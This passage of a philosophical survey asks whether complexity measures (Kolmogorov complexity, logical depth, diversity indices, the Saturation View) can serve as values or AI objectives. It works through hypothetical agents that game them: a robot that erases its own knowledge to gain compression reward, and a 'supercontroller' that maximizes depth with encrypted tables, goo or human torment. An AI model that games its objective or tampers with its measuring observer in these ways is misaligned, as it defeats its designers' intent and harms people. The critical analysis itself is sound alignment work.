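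Their approach works well for heat. They calculate that even if the interpreters between two computers took up 12 gibibytes, far more than any practical interpreter they know of, the computers would agree on the entropy of every system to within 10⁻¹² J/K. That difference is far too small to affect the comparison between a person and a cloud of steam. But 12 gibibytes is about 10¹¹ bits, as much as nearly 70,000 novels compressed with gzip. Realistic interpreters would leave a much smaller gap, though it could still change which of two similar poems scores higher.

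A natural choice of machine and grain would also make it more certain that steam has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a person, without making the highest scorer a better thing to aim for.

Another option, which *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes, is to count only results that hold for every universal machine. This suits claims about the long run. For example, a predictor that sees only 1s will become ever more confident that the next symbol is a 1, whichever machine it uses. But this approach can't rank two different worlds by Kolmogorov complexity, because for any two finite descriptions, some universal machine reverses their order.

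### Choosing an observer by agreement

People could agree on an observer. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would converge on because it stands out. Whatever a particular observer knows goes into a separate store that the machine can read. The computer scientist John Tromp designed one candidate, whose universal program takes up only 425 bits. It is hard to see how human interests could have much influence on a program that small.

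But switching machines can change which of two worlds counts as better, whereas switching from meters to feet never changes which of two tables is longer. Bauwens and colleagues note that if everyone agreed on a machine, "x is simpler than y" would have an objective meaning, though a somewhat arbitrary one. An arbitrary convention is fine for comparing files, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer one world to another when a different convention would reverse the ranking.

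Human interests affect the score mainly through the store of knowledge, the coarse-graining and the choice of regularities. Bauwens and colleagues mention that large language models might supply the probabilities needed to estimate complexity, since these models draw on a huge amount of human experience. People would have to agree on which model to use and what to train it on. Such a score might well match human judgments better than gzip does, but only because the model has learned from what people chose to write about.

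Someone who accepts this can still use the score, just as a museum can use its curators' judgment. This is a bigger problem for Freitas and for Vidal and Delahaye, who meant their rules to apply to aliens too. An alien with different senses and sciences would have no obvious reason to accept a score based on a human observer.

### Raising the score by changing the observer

If a definition refers to whatever observers or computers exist, an agent can raise the score by changing them alone. It could replace the standard computer with one that requires a billion meaningless bits in front of every program. The new computer would still be universal, and every object would gain a billion bits of Kolmogorov complexity. An agent that maximized effective complexity could persuade scientists to care about more regularities. Epiplexity is explicitly defined for an observer with limited computation,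 so an agent could choose whichever limit gave its data the highest score.

Compression progress has a version of this problem even though its formula charges the agent for getting worse. Take the robot that compressed its 1,000-second record of a lamp to 140 bits. Suppose that it erases the rule it found, watches for another 9,000 seconds and then learns the rule again:

| What the robot does | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
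|---|---|---|---|
| Erases the rule | 140 | 1,000 | −860 |
| Watches for 9,000 seconds without the rule | – | – | 0 |
| Learns the rule again | 10,000 | 1,040 | 8,960 |

The robot ends up 8,100 bits ahead because it was ignorant while most of the data arrived. It could repeat this for as long as the lamp kept switching, if each period of ignorance was long enough to offset the initial loss.

The remedy for Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth is to write a particular machine into the definition. That machine is a fixed mathematical object, so the agent can't change the score by rebuilding computers. Measures that depend on an observer's knowledge are harder to protect. A designer could freeze the observer's knowledge at what people know today, but an agent with that goal would have no reason to keep the two kinds of argon apart, even after people had built engines that ran on the difference.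 Letting the observer learn would solve this, but someone would then have to decide which changes to the observer are discoveries and which are tampering.

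## Deciding whether complexity is a sign of value or value itself

Even if everyone agreed on an observer, a complexity score might track something that usually accompanies value rather than value itself. Similarly, a fever often accompanies an infection, but cooling the thermometer doesn't treat the infection. The philosophers who have argued most carefully that complexity is more than a sign of value have in mind something subtler than program length or running time.

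### Unity in variety

Leibniz wrote in 1686 that God chose the world that is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena", meaning that a few simple laws produce a great variety of things. By this standard, a world with shorter laws is better than an equally varied world with longer ones, whereas effective complexity increases with the length of the laws.

Robert Nozick developed a similar idea in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), calling it "organic unity". Among equally unified things, "the degree of organic unity varies directly with the degree of diversity" in their material, and among equally diverse things, it rises with how unified they are. According to *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021), Nozick was looking for the best explanation of rankings people already make, such as preferring paintings that bring varied colors and themes together, theories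 that explain varied data, and humans to worms. He did not claim that organic unity is the only good, and allowed that pleasure might be another.

Nozick's idea also captures a difference that formal measures such as program length miss. A phonograph record has the same structure as the performance it stores, but Nozick thought it need not have the same organic unity, because the relations among the sounds matter in a way that those among the bumps in the groove may not. Applying his idea therefore requires someone to judge which relations matter.

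In 1982 the philosopher Peter Miller proposed "value as richness", a theory meant to explain how a forest could have worth of its own. Theories that base value on pleasure or desire leave out anything without a mind, but a forest can be rich whether or not anyone experiences it.

The most explicit formula comes from Kelly (2014), in *Value Monism, Richness, and Environmental Ethics*. Kelly begins with R = UV, where R is richness, U is unity and V is variety. A blank canvas has no variety and a random one has no unity, so both score very low. But Kelly sees that if variety is simply the lack of unity, one falls whenever the other rises and the product never changes. Kelly therefore follows Leibniz and measures the two in different places:

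R = U(explanation) × V(thing explained)

In the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it, so one short rule explains many different numbers. James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* changes its style throughout, but readers can make sense of the changes because the language matures as the hero grows up. A rule such as "every page has at least ten e's" doesn't count, because it explains nothing about why the book is written as it is.

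This formula rewards scientific theories and novels for something people admire in them, but it can also give a number series a very high score. Kelly prints 17 numbers of the series, 16 of them different. If variety means how many different numbers there are, printing a trillion different ones would multiply the score by about 60 billion without lengthening the rule. Kelly could reply that more numbers of the same sort add little variety of the relevant kind, but the formula doesn't specify which kinds of variety are relevant.

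### A loss that nobody sees

Many people feel that destroying something intricate is a loss even if nobody would ever have seen it. In a well-known 1973 example by the philosopher Richard Routley, the last human being, about to die, destroys every other living thing within reach. Most readers think this is wrong, even though no person will be left to miss what was destroyed.

*The Theoretical Foundations for an Environmental Ethic* compares this case to an older dispute between Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore. Sidgwick thought beauty had no value apart from someone's awareness of it. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore asked readers to compare a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone could ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful world exist. But later in the book, in the chapter *The Ideal*, he called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible"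 compared with the value of being conscious of beauty.

The last person's act may also seem wrong for reasons unrelated to complexity. Some of the victims are animals whose lives could have gone well, and the act reveals something about the person's character. The philosopher Thomas Hill argues that a good person values certain natural things for their own sakes, as part of a broader virtue of appreciating what is good, and that we can accept this without believing that those things have intrinsic value.

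In *Richness Theory*, Mikkelson (2014) goes much further than Moore, holding that everything has some intrinsic value, depending on how varied and harmonious it is inside. Mikkelson compares Kelly's earlier work to that of Copernicus and Darwin, and thinks it has replaced the theory that only beings with feelings matter in themselves.

### Why valuable things might all be complex

On the rival view, complexity and value go together because the things people care about need complicated causes. A mind capable of friendship probably needs an intricate brain, and a symphony takes a lot of work. Moore comes close to this view in *Intrinsic Value*, a chapter of the 1912 book *Ethics*. Moore thinks every intrinsic good seems to be a complex whole with considerable variety, and to include both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. But bad and indifferent things can have all these features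 too.

*The Ideal* warns that even if all valuable wholes had just one property in common, it would not follow that they were valuable solely because of it. This applies to Kelly's argument for a single source of value. Kelly notes that physicists once recognized many separate forces, from rivers, fire and people's hands, but found that they could measure them against one another and eventually explained them all by a few basic ones. Kelly argues that if we can weigh love against knowledge, they probably share a property too. That is a fair reason to look for one, but finding richness in both doesn't show that richness makes them good, because consciousness is also present in both.

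Nozick's evidence has a similar weakness. *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* objects that Nozick cites writers who agree with the proposed rankings but doesn't survey the relevant fields or discuss contrary views. It adds that hardly anyone needs an argument to see pleasure as good, while organic unity lacks that immediate appeal.

### Depth as cost

Szabo (1994) argues in *Measuring Complexity* that logical depth measures how much work went into producing an object, and that calling the object valuable for that reason alone resembles the mistake of Marx's labor theory of value, which bases a product's value on the labor needed to make it. A California condor's DNA is deep because evolution took millions of years to select it from a vast number of failed alternatives. A cow's DNA is about as deep, but a billion other cows carry much the same patterns, so losing one cow is a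 far smaller loss than losing the last condor. Yet someone who needs a meal or a jacket is better off with the cow.

Marx did not count labor spent on useless things, but both this exception and Vidal and Delahaye's condition about well-informed effort need a separate standard of usefulness.

Szabo grants that depth and value often go together, because a part that evolution or a designer has worked on for a long time is more likely to be useful for something else. This makes depth a reasonable clue to value when someone has to decide what to preserve and doesn't yet know what it might be good for.

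Tools and theories raise a different problem, because people usually prefer the simpler of two that do the same job. A simpler tool is cheaper to make and easier to use. A simpler theory that explains the same data is more likely to be true and easier to teach. Szabo gives the example of the Macintosh, whose designers dealt with more complexity to make it simpler for users.

Defenders can fairly reply that Kelly's formula rewards a theory for being short, and that a simple tool can be logically deep if its design took a lot of work to find. So the preference for simplicity counts mainly against measures that reward longer descriptions. But Kelly's formula also rewards variety in the object, and a knife with 40 decorative patterns on its handle cuts no better than a plain one. If defenders count only the variety of things a knife can do, people's purposes again determine what counts.

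### Three ways to separate the two views

These arguments show how complexity could be a sign of value, but not that it is only a sign. To decide whether it is also valuable in itself, we need cases in which complexity is present without the things that usually accompany it, or absent when they are present.

| Comparison | If complexity is the only good | If complexity is only a sign |
|---|---|---|
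| An intricate object that exists alone, or nothing at all | The object is better | They are equally good |
| Two equally complex lives, one joyful and one in agony | They are equally good | The joyful life is better |
| Two worlds with the same minds and welfare, one of which also has more complex unseen objects | The more complex world is better | They are equally good |

Someone who thinks complexity is one good among several can accept the middle column for the first and third comparisons and the right-hand column for the second.

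### Imagining the object alone

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining that it exists "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good. Things that are valuable only as a means fail this isolation test. Money, for example, would be worthless in a universe with nobody to spend it.

Likewise, few people would think a universe containing only a drive full of coin flips was any better than an empty one. The table of puzzle answers has high logical depth, but it hardly seems better when nobody exists to ask the questions.

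But the test sometimes supports the defender. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, apply it to diversity, which is close to the variety in Kelly's formula. They imagine that the universe is about to disappear and that only a small space capsule will survive. They would fill it with a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three of the same thing, even though nobody would ever see them. To make sure they aren't just choosing souvenirs of humanity, they replace these objects with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", about which they know only that the three are different. They still prefer one of each, even if a random process makes the selection.

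This is some evidence that diversity matters to them for its own sake, but it is weak evidence for maximizing diversity, because the comparison gives them almost no other basis for choosing. Someone who picks the varied capsule might also be indifferent between it and an empty one.

Defenders can also question the test of imagining a thing alone. Baum and Owe mention Napoleon's hat, which collectors may value as an end, but only because of its connection to Napoleon. A fossil might similarly matter because of its real history, which imagining it alone would leave out. Moore's principle of organic unities, which differs from Nozick's idea, raises another difficulty for the test. It holds that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, so complexity could be worthless alone and still improve a life that contains it.

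### Equal complexity, opposite lives

The matched-pair test avoids this difficulty by comparing whole lives. Suppose a computer runs two simulated people whose programs are the same except for one bit, which determines whether the person feels joy or agony. The programs are equally long and take the same number of steps, so their Kolmogorov complexity, logical depth and energy use will be almost the same. But nearly everyone would say one life is far better than the other.

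A less exotic example is Mikkelson's proposal, cited by Kelly, to use the number of cell types as a rough guide to an animal's richness. A human has more than 200 cell types, and that number stays the same when the person is in pain from a migraine.

Suffering could be made as rich as a happy life, or richer, if it included many kinds of pain that all followed from one organizing idea. A defender might answer that agony is simpler, because severe pain crowds out thought and breaks up plans, while Kelly argues that happiness "of a certain kind" is rich. This may be true of many actual lives, but it doesn't rule out more elaborate suffering. Baum and Owe consider a capsule that must hold three people in excruciating pain, and tentatively think it would be better if all three had the same kind of pain. If they are right, variety can make bad things worse.

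The matched pair rules out complexity as the only good, but Nozick can accept that result. Moore also offers a pair that supports Nozick's side. He thinks fully appreciating *King Lear* is a more valuable state of mind than a drunkard's intense pleasure in breaking crockery, even if both contain the same amount of pleasure. The person watching the play has a richer experience, but also more knowledge and a better appreciation of beauty, so the example doesn't show which of these makes the state of mind more valuable.

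### Holding minds and welfare fixed

A third test uses the statistical idea of screening off. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but its reading adds nothing if a forecaster already knows the air pressure, so the pressure is said to screen off the reading. Similarly, we can hold fixed which minds exist and how well their lives go, and ask whether more complexity would still make the world better.

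Burying a drive of random numbers on the Moon would add complexity, but it seems to add no value. Other additions are less clear. Baum and Owe would prefer a more diverse group of people in the capsule even if everyone's life went equally well. They also discuss Neil Levy's "assimilation machine", which painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority. The members may benefit, yet many people feel that something valuable has disappeared.

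The loss of a culture is probably the strongest case for a value beyond welfare, but it doesn't clearly support complexity. Levy points out that when there are many cultures, losing one reduces cultural diversity only slightly, which can't explain why people mind so much. They seem to care about that particular culture. An agent following a complexity formula could replace it with an invented culture of equal complexity, but this would not console them.

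Kelly could object that if richness is part of what makes a life go well, holding welfare fixed is unfair because it could hide complexity's contribution. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer largely by damaging DNA. If researchers compared only people with identical damage, smoking might seem to make little difference, even though it is one of the causes. The objection seems right, but it supports a narrower claim, that complexity is good when it enriches someone's life. That claim gives no reason to build anything that nobody will experience.

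### An indicator that nobody needs to value

In cosmology, entropy production has been useful purely as a sign of observers. The cosmological constant makes the universe expand faster and faster, and physicists have tried to predict its value by asking which values would allow the most observers. Nobody knows how to count observers in universes very different from ours, so in 2007 the physicist Raphael Bousso and three colleagues proposed the causal entropic principle, which counts entropy production instead. They reasoned that observers have to obey the second law of thermodynamics, so a region that produces little entropy probably has few of them.

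They calculated the entropy produced within the largest region that one observer could both influence and receive signals from. Most of it comes from dust, which absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared light, emitting roughly a hundred photons for each one absorbed. A large cosmological constant pulls galaxies apart sooner, which leaves fewer stars in the region. A very small constant allows more stars, but they assumed that such values are much rarer among possible universes. Combining the two effects gave a range of likely values that agreed well with the measured one.

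Bousso and colleagues used entropy as a stand-in for observers and did not think it mattered in itself. If physicists could count observers directly, they would no longer need the entropy. Spreading dust around a lifeless star would produce more entropy but no observers. Because entropy was only a stand-in, Bousso and colleagues could also leave out the entropy of black holes, which would otherwise have far exceeded all the rest.

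If complexity is what makes things good, Vidal and Delahaye can't set aside high scorers in this way. They can fairly reply that the example shows only that a useful sign of value need not be valuable itself, and that complexity might be both. But they then need a case in which complexity still matters without the things that usually accompany it, and the capsule is probably the best one available.

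### If judgments differ

Moore accepted that nobody can prove such judgments right or wrong. Someone who has thought carefully about a lifeless but intricate world may still find it better than an empty one. This position is consistent, but it relies on personal judgment rather than a formula, so it can't supply the neutral standard that Freitas wanted for dealings with aliens.

The amount of value matters too. Baum and Owe disagree when they imagine a genie that can rearrange the whole cosmos. One would use diversity only to break ties between otherwise equally good worlds, while the other would give up a little welfare for more diversity. Both think diversity should count for little when other values are at stake.

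Even a small weight on diversity can have large effects if there is no limit on the total. Suppose each new kind of unseen object is worth a billionth of a human life and these values add up. An agent that could make two billion new kinds of object by sacrificing one life would then have a reason to do so. Using diversity only as a tie-breaker avoids this result, but then no amount of diversity could justify even the slightest loss of welfare.

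People who think complexity has no value of its own can still use it as a sign of value. A space probe that can't recognize alien minds might sensibly photograph the most intricate structures first. If it then finds that one of them is a mineral and that something plainer nearby is in pain, the mineral's greater complexity is no reason to attend to it first.

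## Repairing a complexity value and testing it again

A proponent can admit that a formula has a bad maximum and try to repair the formula by adding what it leaves out. Candidates include a link to human history, a limit on how far to pursue the score, a preference for variety, a requirement that someone be conscious, and a separate measure of welfare. Each addition changes the formula, so the search for what scores highest has to start again.

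### Depth that depends on human history

The LessWrong post *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* looks for a goal to give a "supercontroller", a machine that can optimize anything. Its author wanted to prevent the end of human history without having to spell out human values, and proposed maximizing

f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u)

Here u is the state of the universe at some future time, h is a record of humanity up to now, and D(u) is the logical depth of u. D(u/h) is the depth of u for a computer that already has h. The author hoped this would favor computation that builds on human history and penalize computation that doesn't.

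One reader suggested that the machine might overwrite human brains so that their neurons stored the running times of halting programs. The author replied that this would increase D(u), which is in the denominator. The reader then imagined a machine that used people as the parts of a giant computer. The author answered that the computer's depth wouldn't come from anything human, and contrasted it with a world where everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. The reader saw no reason why the two worlds should differ in depth at the level of physics.

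Another reader compared two futures that differ only in whether someone stubs a toe a minute from now. Nothing in the formula ensures that the painless future scores higher. The author said the aim was only to keep humanity in existence, which seemed easier because people survive stubbed toes all the time. But they do so in a world without a supercontroller. The reader pointed out that preserving humanity means ranking its survival above every alternative a powerful machine could think of. The machine might torture people if they happened to produce the most depth when pain made them think frantically.

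The most damaging objection used a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. Suppose h includes a million random bits, such as accidents of mutation in human DNA, and the machine uses them to encrypt a table of answers to a million puzzles that take a billion steps each. As with the encrypted library, the table is deep only for someone who has the key. It is 10¹⁵ steps deep for a computer with h but only about a million steps deep for one without it, so the ratio is about a billion. The author had expected the ratio to stay between 0 and 1. To get this score, the machine would have to leave nothing else deep in the universe. It would also have to destroy every other copy of the key, because the key and the table together are deep even for a computer without h.

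The author conceded that there was "something seriously wrong" with the formulas. A second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, replaced the ratio with a difference:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

The repaired value is the number of computing steps that knowing h saves. The author compares two futures of equal depth. In one, human life and culture continue. In the other, crystals cover the Earth and produce grey goo (tiny self-copying machines). Knowing h saves many steps in computing the first future and hardly any in computing the second, so the first scores higher.

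But the author had also estimated that knowing a string can't save many more steps than the string's own depth. If so, g can't go much above D(h), which is 100 in the table, and a universe reaches that limit as soon as it contains an exact copy of h.

| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | First formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues and all its records survive | 120 | 20 | 0.17 | 100 |
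| A drive holds h and the rest of the universe is blank | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The machine freezes people and makes goo that runs long calculations | 1,100 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 100 |
| The goo runs the calculations and no trace of people remains | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first formula ranks the last of these four highest, which is the disaster the author wanted to prevent. The revised formula ranks it lowest but can't distinguish between the other three. If living people lose any of their old records, the drive ranks highest.

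In the comments on *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, the author brought up the frozen people and the goo, and thought extra depth might raise the score. But the extra depth adds equally to both terms, so their difference stays the same. Another reader expected the machine to hash h repeatedly and fill the universe with the output. By the same estimate, this scores no higher than the drive, but it requires people just as little.

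The author's defense is that h contains human values somewhere, since it describes people's brains and culture. The drive contains them in that sense too, but nobody acts on them. One reader objected that the proposal depended almost entirely on h and asked why the programmers shouldn't just tell the machine to preserve h. The author answered that listing everything that might matter is easier than defining what is essential about humanity. That is a fair point about how to write h, but it doesn't explain what depth adds.

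This repair replaces complexity with humanity as the good. An alien civilization as deep as ours would add nothing to the score, because h doesn't describe it. The author even worried that the first formula might make the machine needlessly hostile to extraterrestrial life.

### Stopping short of the maximum

The author and one reader suspected that the best futures would score high on the first formula, but not highest. Another reader said the same would be true if a machine scored futures by using flying cameras to count smiling people. Perhaps an agent should therefore use the formula's score without maximizing it.

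The agent could stop at a threshold, such as the complexity of present-day Earth. It would then have no reason to convert the rest of the galaxy, but it could still replace the Earth with a drive that has the same score, since both would meet the threshold and the drive is probably easier to maintain.

Another repair is to give complexity diminishing returns, for example by having the agent maximize C/(C + k) instead of the complexity C, where k is a positive constant. The new score rises whenever C does, so the same outcome still scores highest, but the agent treats risk differently. The new score can't exceed 1, so an agent that can have 0.9 for certain should refuse any gamble with less than a 90% chance of success if failure brings nothing. If the score had no ceiling, the agent might risk everything on a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous score.

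Applying diminishing returns to each object separately changes which outcome scores highest, but the new outcome is no better. If an object is worth the square root of its complexity, one object of complexity 100 is worth 10, while a hundred objects of complexity 1 are worth 100 in total, so the agent would make a great many simple objects.

An agent could also rank a list of plans and choose at random from the top tenth. Suppose the list has a million plans, and the ten with the highest scores lead to worthless worlds. A maximizer is certain to pick one of those ten, while an agent that chooses at random from the best 100,000 has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. This protects well if the list consists of plans that people might ordinarily make. But if the list consists of every way to fill a drive with bits, and the score is Kolmogorov complexity, almost every entry is noise, so the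 agent will almost certainly pick noise.

All of these limits make sense for someone who distrusts the measure, but they don't change what the theory counts as good. If complexity is the only good, the lifeless drive is still the best world, even though the agent refrains from building it. A proponent who is glad that the agent refrains must care about something besides complexity.

### Variety instead of quantity

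Another fault is that adding up the depths of separate objects rewards mass copying. A preference for variety deals with this. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines a computer that can emulate a human life. Someone uses it to run the life of a woman, Alice, N times. The emulations are isolated from the world and use the same random numbers, so every run is identical. Kent asks whether the copies are worth N lives or only about one. Copying Alice would probably take fewer resources than scanning N different brains, so anyone who thinks the copies are worth as much as N different people has a reason to make copies.

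A rule that gives no credit for exact copies is easy to evade, because an agent can change one meaningless detail in each copy. Near-copies need a discount too. Ecologists have measures that provide one, which Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, study in general form. One of them is

diversity = 1 / Σ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of type i, Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between types i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all pairs. This is 1 divided by the average similarity of two individuals picked at random.

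Leinster and Meckes give the example of a pond with two very similar species of frog and one species of newt. If the frog species have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the newts, a pond with equal numbers of each species has a diversity of 1.88. The highest possible diversity is 2.05, reached with about 26% of each frog species and 49% newts. Other measures in the family give rare species more or less weight, but Leinster and Meckes prove that a single mix maximizes all of them.

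When the types have nothing in common, diversity is highest when each has an equal share. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated kinds of experience, half pleasant and half painful. A world with equal shares of the 500 pleasant kinds has a diversity of 500. Adding the painful kinds in the same shares raises it to 1,000, so the highest-scoring world includes every kind of suffering.

The collection doesn't have to be large. Leinster and Meckes point out that burning down half of a well-mixed forest leaves its diversity unchanged, because the measure depends only on each species' share of the total. The most diverse mix can also leave out some types. If contentment has a similarity of 0.8 to both joy and calm, which have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, then the most diverse mix of the three is half joy and half calm.

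This theory still has a single formal good, but that good is variety rather than complexity. A thousand very different but simple objects would score as well as a thousand intricate ones.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), by William MacAskill with Christian Tarsney, avoids the collection of suffering by starting from welfare. It sorts experiences into types and places similar types close together in a kind of landscape. Each additional unit of happiness in a region adds less value than the last, and the region's total value approaches a limit. In a simplified version, x units of happiness in a region are worth x/(x + 1). If we ignore the effect on neighboring regions, 9 units of one type are worth 0.9, while 3 units of each of three types are worth 3 × 0.75, or 2.25. Suffering is valued by the same function with a minus sign, so a new kind of torture makes the world worse.

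MacAskill and Tarsney defend variety by asking what people would choose within one very long life. Most would probably prefer many wonderful experiences to endless repetition of the best one, even if the repetition never bored them. If the boundaries between people don't matter much morally, the same preference should apply across lives.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from variety between lives. The essay *The reified referent* illustrates this with two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In one world, one of them has a foot massage and the other a wonderful meal. In the other, both have the meal. All of these experiences are equally pleasant. The Saturation View ranks the first world higher, although neither person is better off in it. MacAskill, in a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, accepts that the claim concerns the overall pattern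 of value and not a benefit to anyone. He adds that a rule against such claims would also deny that art or nature has value of its own. The essay's reasoning also applies to inequality, which nobody in a sealed room feels either. The essay seems to accept that inequality between people who never meet doesn't matter, but many readers won't.

The Saturation View handles suffering less well. If a region already contains 999 units of suffering, its value is −0.999. Another 1,000 units would lower that only to −0.9995, so a barely pleasant experience of a new type, worth about 0.001, would more than make up for them. Forethought calls this "cheap suffering" and considers the handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against the view. Setting an extremely high limit on how much suffering can count would make such cases rare but still possible. Removing the limit would rule them out, but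 then even a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh any amount of bliss.

The view also implies that torture of many kinds is worse than the same amount of torture of one kind. MacAskill finds that conclusion only slightly intuitive and suggests that a variant of the view could treat all suffering as a single type.

This is a plural theory in spirit, because welfare and variety both affect how good a world is. Complexity matters only as one feature, along with sensory quality and content, that might distinguish types of experience, so a complex joy isn't better than an equally pleasant simple one.

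### Counting only what someone experiences

A proponent who wants complexity to play a larger part could count it only in conscious lives:

V = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where cᵢ is the complexity of the i-th individual's experience. This excludes hard drives, glowing wires and hot gas, provided that someone can say which systems are conscious, a question Φ hasn't settled. The highest scorer is now whoever has the most elaborate experiences, and these could be elaborate torments. The formula therefore has to tell pleasant experiences from unpleasant ones, for example by giving unpleasant ones a minus sign.

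Putting a minus sign on the complexity of unpleasant experiences produces strange rankings if nothing else changes. Suppose a chess player's experience has a complexity of 100 and a toddler's has 20. A slight headache that makes the chess player's afternoon barely unpleasant would count as −100, while a severe burn would count as −20 for the toddler. To rank the burn as worse, the formula also has to include how good or bad each experience is.

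Complexity may add little to a value that already counts how good experiences are. Learning how a fugue works can make listening to it more rewarding, but a measure of how good the experience is already includes that reward. Adding value for complexity would count the reward twice. *The reified referent* makes a similar point about novelty that someone feels. Complexity adds value of its own only if, when two experiences are equally good for the people having them, the more complex one is better. Someone can consistently believe this, and Nozick might have, but it makes complexity one good among several, and the proponent still has to say how it combines with welfare.

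### Adding complexity to welfare or multiplying them

Let W be the total welfare in a world and C its complexity, each on some agreed scale.

| World | W | C | W + C | W × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A varied, happy civilization | 80 | 60 | 140 | 4,800 |
| A simple, contented village | 90 | 10 | 100 | 900 |
| A drive full of puzzle answers and no minds | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Elaborate misery | −50 | 1,000 | 950 | −50,000 |
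| Plain misery | −50 | 10 | −40 | −500 |
| One faintly pleasant life beside an enormous drive | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Addition ranks both the lifeless drive and the elaborate misery above the happy civilization. Giving complexity a hundredth of the weight fixes those two cases, but the enormous drive would still get 10,000 points. Only a cap solves the problem, because if complexity can add at most 5 points, no drive can outrank either happy world. The village then comes first with 95 points.

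Multiplying complexity by welfare gives the lifeless drive a score of zero, which seems right, and ranks the civilization above the village. But the enormous drive still scores highest once somebody faintly happy lives beside it. Suppose an agent can turn each of 100 units of resources into either one point of welfare or one point of complexity. The product is highest at 50 points of each, so the agent would use half of its resources to produce puzzle answers that nobody wants.

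Counting only the complexity of people's experiences prevents that, but still allows other bad trades. Multiplying welfare by complexity would rank a life with a welfare of 1 and a complexity of 1,000 above one with a welfare of 90 and a complexity of 10. If welfare were negative, an agent could also raise the score from −50,000 to −500 by destroying 99% of the complexity and leaving everyone just as unhappy.

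A bounded multiplier is safer. If complexity could raise the value of a happy world by at most 10%, an agent would sacrifice very little welfare for it. The LessWrong proposals cite as one advantage of the first formula that a score between 0 and 1 is easy to combine with other functions. Both ways of combining complexity with other values produce pluralist theories, and the versions that avoid bad maxima do so by limiting how much complexity can count.

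### The "net positive" condition

In *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, Solis combines complexity with other concerns without using numbers. Solis argues that moral agents should preserve and enhance things with deep informational content, provided they are "net positive". Solis thinks every existing complexity metric is flawed, so the theory identifies complex systems by their features. These systems have many interacting parts without central control, use a flow of energy, organize themselves, and behave in ways nobody could predict from the parts. Most experts also require them to adapt.

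These criteria exclude tables of puzzle answers and frozen records. They also exclude symphonies and novels, which Solis values only for what they mean to someone.

Something is not net positive if it intentionally or needlessly harms other things with deep informational content, or if it is less complex than something it substantially harms. The smallpox virus counts as a complex system, but Solis thinks the misery it causes outweighs any reason to preserve it. That judgment relies on welfare, which Solis tries to connect to order by arguing that a healthy body has fewer possible arrangements than a failing one. But a torturer could hold someone in one exact state of agony, which would be just as specific as any state of health.

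The argument for valuing complex systems in themselves is that without them there would be no moral agents, and so no ethics. This shows that complex systems are necessary for ethics, but so is the Sun. Solis leaves out the Sun because people can't significantly affect it, which has no bearing on whether the Sun is good in itself.

Without a scale, the theory has no strict maximum, but some troubling cases still rank high under it. An ecosystem of machines that copy themselves and adapt on a dead planet would meet every condition and harm nobody. Under the theory it would be good in itself, even though the machines could not enjoy or suffer anything. If the machines became more complex than humanity and people began breaking them up for parts, people would count as the lesser complexity doing the harm.

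In practice this is a pluralist theory, because avoiding misery counts alongside complexity. Solis suggests the theory may work best as a foundation for other ethical theories that are easier to apply. Those theories would have to explain why the misery smallpox causes counts against it, since the virus's complexity gives no reason to oppose it.
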